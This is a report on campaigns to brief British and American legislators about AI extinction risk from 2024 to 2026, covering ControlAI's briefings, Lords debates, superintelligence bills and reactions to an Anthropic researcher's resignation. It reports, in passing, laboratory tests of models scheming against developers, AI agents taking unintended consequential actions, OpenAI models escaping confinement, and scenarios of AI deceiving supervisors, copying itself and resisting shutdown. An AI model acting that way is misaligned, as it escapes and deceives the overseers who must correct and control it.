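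## Briefing the British Parliament on extinction risk from AI, 2024 to 2026

When García Martínez briefed British legislators, she relied most on a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The hundreds of people who signed it included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

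The sentence is about priority, with feasibility assumed. It includes no scenario or probability, and would probably have attracted fewer of those names if it had. People can sign it whether they expect AI to escape human control or fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, and whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. The drawback is that readers learn that the signatories are worried, but not what they expect to happen.

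### A 45-minute briefing

García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The group began contacting British legislators in December 2024, with about three staff on the task and no contacts in Parliament. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 legislators. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She first looked for legislators interested in AI, but this was slow, so she also wrote to others without an introduction. More agreed to meet her than she expected, some only after repeated reminders.

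Two ControlAI staff usually led each 45-minute briefing. Between 80 and 85% of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as working on a speech. They welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner alone has little authority to answer. She instead presents the 2023 statement with its list of signatories, and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. Legislators scan the page and sometimes remark on a name they know, such as Bill Gates. Some are uneasy that the people building the technology signed it. She explains what worries the signatories only after legislators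 have seen the list.

She briefly explains that engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns its abilities from data, so it is "grown, not built", and even its developers understand little of how it works. She quotes Amodei's guess that they understand perhaps 3%, and mentions laboratory tests in which AI models have schemed against their developers' intentions. To show that loss of control is a respectable subject, she can cite the International AI Safety Report, or a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

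The next argument compares AI with other dangerous industries. A drug company has to complete trials before it sells a medicine, and a manufacturer needs a certificate before its aircraft carries passengers. García Martínez thinks a critic would have to argue either that AI is unlike these industries or that their safety standards are too strict. But aviation regulators know which tests an aircraft must pass, whereas nobody has devised a test that would show a superintelligent system to be safe. Requiring developers to prove safety first would therefore amount to a ban until such a test exists. ControlAI wants a ban, but a legislator who accepts the comparison may not realise that it leads to one.

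García Martínez cites a poll that ControlAI ran with the polling company YouGov to show that voters care. It found that 79% of people in Britain supported a new AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Few people oppose safety when a pollster mentions no drawbacks, so these figures suggest that a law would be popular, but not that voters would put it ahead of hospitals or housing. She also brings newspaper articles, which legislators often ask to keep.

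The briefing ends with a request to sign ControlAI's own statement. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto.

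Signing this statement commits an MP to less than it appears to. On extinction, signatories agree only that experts have warned of it, which is a matter of record. Labour MPs who sign are asking the government to do what their party has already promised.

### Recipes, company boards and defeatism

The main obstacle was a lack of staff. MPs typically have three to five, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly anyone in these offices has time to study AI.

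Experience with chatbots made the danger harder to take seriously. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Others assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to deceive anyone. A few suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She answered that independent scientists were giving the same warning.

One legislator believed that a company's board would stop any of its AI systems that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez recommends asking people who believe this whether boards always prevent harm, since most will quickly admit that they don't.

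Defeatism was harder to answer. Some legislators asked how governments that had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. She replied that this was why they should act before companies released it. That is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't explain why regulators who failed at the easier task of removing videos would be able to manage advanced AI.

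### Counting the signatures

By May 2025, one in three of the legislators ControlAI had met had signed the statement, although people had told ControlAI that none would sign one with such strong wording. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported more than 110 British supporters by January 2026 and a success rate of about one in two. In a later assessment, a member of the group Torchbearer Community (username lgonza) and a co-author counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and put the rate at 48.5%.

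The assessment is an outside estimate only in a loose sense. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The assessment discloses all of this.

The later rate is higher partly because lgonza and the co-author counted differently. They excluded politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without one, while the earlier figure was a share of everyone ControlAI had met. The campaign also had another year to follow up with people who hesitated and to improve its presentation, and politicians it met later could see that many colleagues had signed. AI also became more capable and more prominent in the news. The published figures do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

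At least 160 meetings had taken place by May 2026. If 48.5% of them led to a signature, meetings account for about 78 of the 125 supporters, so more than a third may have signed in some other way, such as by email.

The biggest weakness in the evidence is that it has no comparison group, so nobody can say how many minds the briefings changed. Everyone in the 48.5% calculation had agreed to attend a meeting about AI, and some might have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the statement. ControlAI could test this by offering briefings to a random half of the legislators it has not yet contacted and sending the other half only the statement. It could also ask about their views before and after, as the researchers did at the Harvard talk.

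lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns instead. Three of them sought support from national legislators for a specific measure:

| Campaign | Aim | Support | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 legislators, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on membership of the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months |
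| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 MPs | 3½ years |

The assessment concludes that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources. However, the People's Pledge recruited nearly twice as many MPs in less time. It had a rich chairman, a sympathetic press and a familiar issue, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for three people with an unfamiliar cause. But ControlAI's total of about 46 MPs is only 7% of the House of Commons, while the Big Ask gained the support of 64% of MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act.

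### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable. He thanked ControlAI for help with his speech (Hansard, 2026). He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it.

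Several speakers used points from ControlAI's briefings. Baroness Foster explained that developers grow AI systems rather than building them piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted the 3% figure. Baroness Cass left out some of her quotations because other peers had already used them. García Martínez had said that legislators need arguments they can remember and repeat, and these peers evidently remembered ControlAI's. Because they drew on the same briefings, counting the speakers would overstate how many had reached their view independently.

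Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, was more sceptical. She said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and that, according to a growing number of experts, language models might never reach that level without some kind of physical body. No later speaker answered this in any detail. Baroness Harding made perhaps the most useful suggestion, to copy the Warnock committee of the 1980s. That committee proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Britain therefore had a rule before scientists could reach the limit, and the rule has lasted about 40 years.

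Lord Leong answered for the government and accepted none of Lord Fairfax's three requests. He said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, such as in a bank or hospital. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government's research body, which had tested more than 30 advanced models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave developers "a free pass". Lord Leong replied that officials were still working out at which level to regulate.

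On 26 January a second minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable" (Hansard (2026)). Her remark directly challenged the scenario's feasibility, and the 2023 statement did not help answer it.

Three days later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He argued that countries had agreed arms treaties during the Cold War and a ban on chemical weapons after it. Most of the disagreement was about whether a moratorium could work (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought it desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, who had spoken to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought it could not be enforced. He suggested looking at whether companies should be legally required to open their models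 to the institute's tests, which now depend on voluntary agreements.

Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would continue to develop superintelligence in secret while Britain held back. He said it would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. That is doubtful if superintelligence needs enormous data centres, and Lord Goldsmith had already observed that the most advanced chips depend on a few specialised machines that governments could monitor. Peers had about four minutes each, which left little time to test the two claims against each other.

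The shortage of time also affected the accuracy of the figures quoted. Lord Strasburger told the House that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the much larger survey of 2023, the median answer was 5%, so most researchers gave less than 10%. A 5% risk is still alarming, and the corrected figure would still have supported his argument.

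Baroness Lloyd said the government would take further action if necessary but could not speculate about legislation. She neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She ended by saying Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI, almost the opposite of what Lord Hunt had proposed.

### A bill, a letter and a refusal

ControlAI then worked on legislation with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. In March 2026 he and more than ten others proposed amending a cyber security bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

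On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that over the summer AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported incidents. The next day Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would ban developing and using superintelligence, punish offenders with fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

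ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. It covers systems that can seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". An inspector would struggle to apply this definition to a system that nobody has finished building. The bill also creates monitoring and control powers that would cover earlier stages of development. Its effect would depend heavily on where officials drew the line between an ordinary advanced model and a forbidden step towards superintelligence.

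Sobel spoke mainly about national security and sovereignty. He compared superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", a phrase familiar from the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. Politicians can defend this framing more easily than a prediction of extinction, but it also makes it easier for a government to offer narrower security measures instead of a ban, as this one did. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government declined to support it but said it was exploring targeted action on national security risks.

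On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament rarely passes a backbencher's bill without government support, because it gives such bills little time.

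Ministers did not rule out other laws. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later Lord Wood of Anfield, for the Foreign Office, answered a question from Lord Goldsmith about what discussions Britain was holding on international regulation of superintelligence. He repeated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, and described shared research and testing but no talks on a treaty. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

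### The prime minister's warning

Ben Lake, a Welsh MP from Plaid Cymru, secured a debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November in the main chamber of the House of Commons. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the chamber's first on the subject.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 to agree in a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how well they manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for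 good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

This is much closer to ControlAI's position than the ministers' answers in January. Burnham treated loss of control as an urgent problem and promised to use the G20 presidency, as the September letter had asked. But the plan does not include a ban and would let companies keep developing more powerful AI as long as people stayed in control of it.

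It is hard to say how much of the change was due to ControlAI. Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend, and a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions seemed to have involved AI. The MP Liam Byrne pointed out that his committee's report, published a fortnight earlier, contained many of the same principles (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). ControlAI's briefings had probably made Parliament more receptive, but the summer's incidents and the institute's letter gave the prime minister more direct reasons to act.

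### What a signature is worth

Legislators routinely rely on experts, and an MP shouldn't have to study machine learning before forming a view on AI. Citing the names on the 2023 statement is a quick and honest way to show that the worry is serious, but the list includes only people who agreed to sign. In Field's survey of AI experts, 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. A legislator who has seen only the list may not know how to respond when a minister says that experts are divided.

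A legislator also risks little by signing. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment, but a signature does not oblige anyone to spend money or vote against their party, and ControlAI's own poll suggests that most voters would approve. The September letter was a better test of conviction, because it backed a ban that the government opposed. ControlAI had 93 supporters in the two Houses of Parliament in May. If everyone who signed the letter was among them, about three-quarters of those supporters were willing to go further than the original statement. That suggests real conviction, although a vote on the bill would be stronger evidence.

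Campaigners reply that awareness has to come first. Andrea argues that no country will take on the burden of preventing superintelligence until its politicians understand the danger, and that ControlAI often meets legislators who have never heard of it. Sobel himself joined ControlAI's coalition of supporters and later introduced its bill. ControlAI is also a small group that rarely meets ministers. lgonza and a co-author report that, between late 2024 and the end of 2025, official records show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

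This is a good defence of starting with famous names, and the debates, amendment and bill show that some supporters did more than sign. But Andrea also says that countries need "genuine understanding", and a list of signatories can't provide it. ControlAI could add a page to its briefing that sets out the steps by which AI might cause extinction, the evidence for each, and which steps experts dispute. The four requirements from the RAND exercise would be a reasonable starting point. Fewer legislators might sign, but those who did would have an answer the next time a minister questioned whether superintelligence was achievable.

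## AI company staff and the US Congress: the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the day Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in London, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked there for four months and at OpenAI before that. By the next day X had counted more than 110 million views of his post, and by the end of the week dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action.

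### What the researchers said

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball quotes Coxon as writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon added that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", perhaps by "the end of the decade".

Two current Anthropic employees supported him. Evan Hubinger leads a team that studies alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes his reply: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The other, Samuel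 Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036. Some of the coverage soon omitted this difference. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), for example, reported Coxon as claiming that AI could kill everyone "within a decade", more than double the time he had given.

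Coxon and Marks also made claims about what developers believe. These are easier to support than claims about what AI will do, because colleagues can confirm them, and two did so within hours. But the word "could" is compatible with almost any probability, and neither man said how many developers shared the belief. Only Hubinger gave a number, a personal estimate. It is far higher than the median forecast of AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which was a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100.

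The warnings included little about how people would die. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, quotes Coxon's prediction of superhuman AI that could break into any computer and "acquire real power and resources". This describes how AI might become powerful, but not why it would use that power to kill everyone or how it would reach the last survivors. Coxon opened with the kind of bare claim that García Martínez had advised British campaigners to avoid, but the names of Coxon's former employers gave it an authority that campaigners lack.

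### Journalists supply the scenarios

Within a day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was explaining to readers what the researchers feared. It described three paths to catastrophe:

- People use AI to design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or cripple essential infrastructure.
- An AI system deceives its supervisors, copies itself and resists being shut down.
- AI improves itself faster than people can understand or contain, until nobody can control the result.

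The second and third paths end with loss of control, not extinction. Of the four requirements that Vermeer's team at RAND identified, the list covers concealment fairly well. It doesn't explain why an AI would adopt extinction as an objective or how it would keep running after human society had collapsed.

Coxon gave slightly more detail on Fox News. According to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, he warned that self-improving AI might be able to take over the world by the end of the decade unless development slowed, and that an arms race would be disastrous. By the end of September, Klare was using the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped, to explain how AI might "go rogue". OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July.

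The incident is good evidence that a model can escape confinement, but weaker evidence for Klare's larger claim that a superintelligent AI would pursue interests of its own. OpenAI was using the models to attack secure systems at the time, and a system that goes too far in an assigned task is dangerous but has not necessarily acquired a purpose of its own.

### Three days in Congress

Hubinger's and Marks's replies made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, and legislators responded quickly. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, wrote that "Congress needs to convene a special session on AI". Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington had to wake up. Most of the legislators who called for action were Democrats, but Solender also counted a handful of Republicans.

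Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted the Kill Switch Act, his bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require the biggest AI companies to be able to disable their systems quickly. Moran was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, a temporary panel with members from both parties. Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders.

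Republican leaders controlled both chambers and showed no such urgency. The House had only four more working days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill about data centres. On 17 September Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and on 14 September he called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as well-written posts expressing fear of change and of data centres. He thought competition and cooperation between companies and the government could reduce the risks enough. Michael was not a neutral judge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was suing over it.

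A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the legislator supported a select committee, because it could learn about AI so that other members' staff would not have to. People who give warnings can evidently lose a listener's trust and still win support for a modest step. British legislators' offices were also short of staff.

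### Why this warning, and who was ready for it

Ball points out that Coxon's message was not new. Bostrom had published a book on superintelligence in 2014, Stephen Hawking had repeated the warning for years, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Ball suggests that Coxon's post may have been a last straw for people already uneasy about AI.

The best evidence that Coxon's resignation itself influenced legislators concerns a bill that Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were drafting. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the negotiations said the resignation was a large part of the motivation. LaCasse also gives weight to the summer's cyber incidents, and Coxon had the advantage of speaking seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure.

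Before he spoke, campaign groups in the United States and Britain had also been drafting laws and treaties, and the AI Futures Project had a detailed plan for an agreement with China. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety, mentions the Center for AI Policy's Responsible AI Act, ControlAI's draft and a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The writer wants an ambitious text ready for the next large incident, "something like a PATRIOT or CARES Act".

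Having a draft ready makes sense because legislators have little time to write one in a crisis. But the Patriot Act is also Cremer and Kemp's example of how fear can lead to sweeping powers with little debate. A draft published before the crisis at least gives critics time to study it.

Details matter even in modest bills, some of which would license independent organisations to test AI models. ethanelasky had heard of draft conditions that might exclude established testers such as METR. One would admit only for-profit organisations, and another would stop testers from hiring people who had recently left an AI company. The hiring restriction is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but it could keep out many of the people who know how to test these systems.

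### A ban with a wide definition

Sanders and Casar released their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, and make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

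The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which resembles ControlAI's British draft. The second covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Depending on how officials read "broad range", it might already cover models on sale. A legislator who wants to stop only a future danger would have good reason to ask for a narrower definition.

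*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might go extremely well or extremely badly.

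Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control and noted that even Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example answers the objection that rivals never cooperate. But inspectors could count missiles, and the AI Futures Project found that much of the technology needed to check a pause on AI did not yet exist.

### What became of the proposals

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance of passing anything before the election had almost gone. On 29 September, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled.

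The Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. By early December the main proposals stood as follows:

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Special session | Bring Congress together to deal with AI | House leaders showed no interest before the election |
| Kill Switch Act | Make large AI companies able to disable their systems | In committee |
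| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Regulate catastrophic risks from AI | Talks stalled; still a draft in November |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced, with little chance in the old Congress |
| Select committee | Give one panel responsibility for AI | Under discussion for 2027 |

Bills that have not passed by 3 January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The select committee has the best prospects, since a chamber can create one without the president's signature. The Associated Press reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up safeguards quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, was urging the two chambers to form a joint committee (*A Congressional Joint Select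 Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*). Some members of Congress dislike the idea because it would take work away from existing committees. Members have also formed a bipartisan caucus on AI (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

Passing a law is harder, because Trump can veto it and the Democrats would need many Republican votes to override the veto. AI safety will also have to compete with other technology investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists Democrats' plans to investigate data centres, surveillance, social media platforms and the chipmaker Nvidia. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia.

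An AI program built by one of Jeffries's staff shows how ordinary political considerations might affect the response to an extinction warning. The program analyzed colleagues' posts and suggested what Jeffries might say. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation, the program recommended hearings "rather than a bill". It also advised Jeffries not to echo Coxon's concerns, because Anthropic had given money to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he had not known about the program and had never used its material.

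### What voters were worried about

Opinion polls gave politicians a reason to act on AI, though not necessarily on extinction risk. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. As with ControlAI's British poll, almost everyone supports "guardrails" when the question mentions no trade-offs.

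*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and many people who oppose a data centre are thinking of their electricity bill. Voters also voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In another poll, which Cappelletti cites, 53% were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

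Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which campaign against the AI industry's political influence, together opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing against the party. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that voters want limits on AI, but not that they want a ban on superintelligence.

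### Who benefits from the warning

Ball mainly objects that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He argues that companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand. On this view, when companies call a product dangerous enough to end humanity, they are also saying how powerful it is and implying that only its makers are qualified to discuss it. Lennard makes the related complaint that such talk distracts from present harms, but Ball is more concerned with who counts as an expert.

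Others suspected a financial motive. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that some people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing". Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money. If every company slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind.

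Defenders of the researchers can point to what some of the researchers gave up. Coxon surrendered his shares in Anthropic when he left. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, and he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a bill that could put people in prison for developing what their employers hope to build. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product is also strange marketing. Axios noted that other people saw the same post as a communications blunder.

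The industry was also divided. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that supports binding safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a network that opposes most regulation, as did each of two prominent technology investors. Anthropic may still benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, so its donations do not prove good faith. But it is hard to see how the industry could be using one story for its own benefit when its members spend heavily on opposite sides.

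Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim but isn't evidence that the claim is false. Legislators should therefore ask for testimony from people outside the industry, as Kent wanted for particle colliders, and judge each step of the scenario separately.

Ball's point about expertise helps in judging Hubinger's 10%. People who build AI are well placed to say how quickly it is improving and whether they can control it, but they have no special knowledge of whether a pathogen could reach isolated communities or whether an AI could keep power stations running without people. On those steps, Hubinger's estimate deserves no more weight than an epidemiologist's or an engineer's, and probably less.

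### Ten years or three

Short deadlines make the case for priority much simpler. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, politicians do not need to care about distant generations to take it seriously. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, nearly all of them people already alive. For the United States alone, lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9% would be worth, before discounting:

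340 million people × 0.1% × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

The risk would also fit the assessments governments already make. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, the chance within five years would be about 5.1%. That would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood on the British register's scale, the same as a pandemic, though the score would be only as reliable as Hubinger's estimate. Loss of control has usually been difficult to place on such a scale because people who warned of it spoke of this century rather than the next five years.

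Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September, gave the most alarming deadline. That month he wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. In November, according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover might leave many people alive, but a permanent one could still be an existential catastrophe.

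If Christiano is right, speed matters more than it did in any British debate. A select committee that spent all of 2027 hearing evidence would use about a third of the time he gave. Such a short timeline would favour measures that can start at once, such as incident reporting, over a new agency that would take years to staff.

The drawback of a short deadline is that it soon passes. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that Hubinger's 10% is right and that the true risk is 0.1%. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the legislator should still give Hubinger's figure a probability of:

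0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

Survival is almost no evidence against Hubinger's 10% risk estimate, because he also expected people to survive. It would be stronger evidence against Christiano's "high risk". If that meant 50%, a figure invented for illustration, three years without a takeover would lower the legislator's confidence in Christiano's estimate from 50% to about 33%.

Few people will do this calculation. Newspapers reported a change in Kokotajlo's forecast as a delay to doomsday, and opponents of nuclear winter used Sagan's mistake about Kuwait against the theory. If 2031 arrives without a disaster, many people will think Anthropic's staff said AI would kill everyone by 2030, although Coxon said only that it could. The next warning would then be easier to ignore, even if AI had become more dangerous.

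Researchers could reduce this drawback by also predicting events that should happen sooner if they are right. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2027 a model will be able to copy itself to outside computers and stay there for a month despite attempts to remove it. They should also say in advance which results would make them less worried. Congress could then check the warning while there was still time to act on it, much as it checked NASA's progress in finding asteroids.
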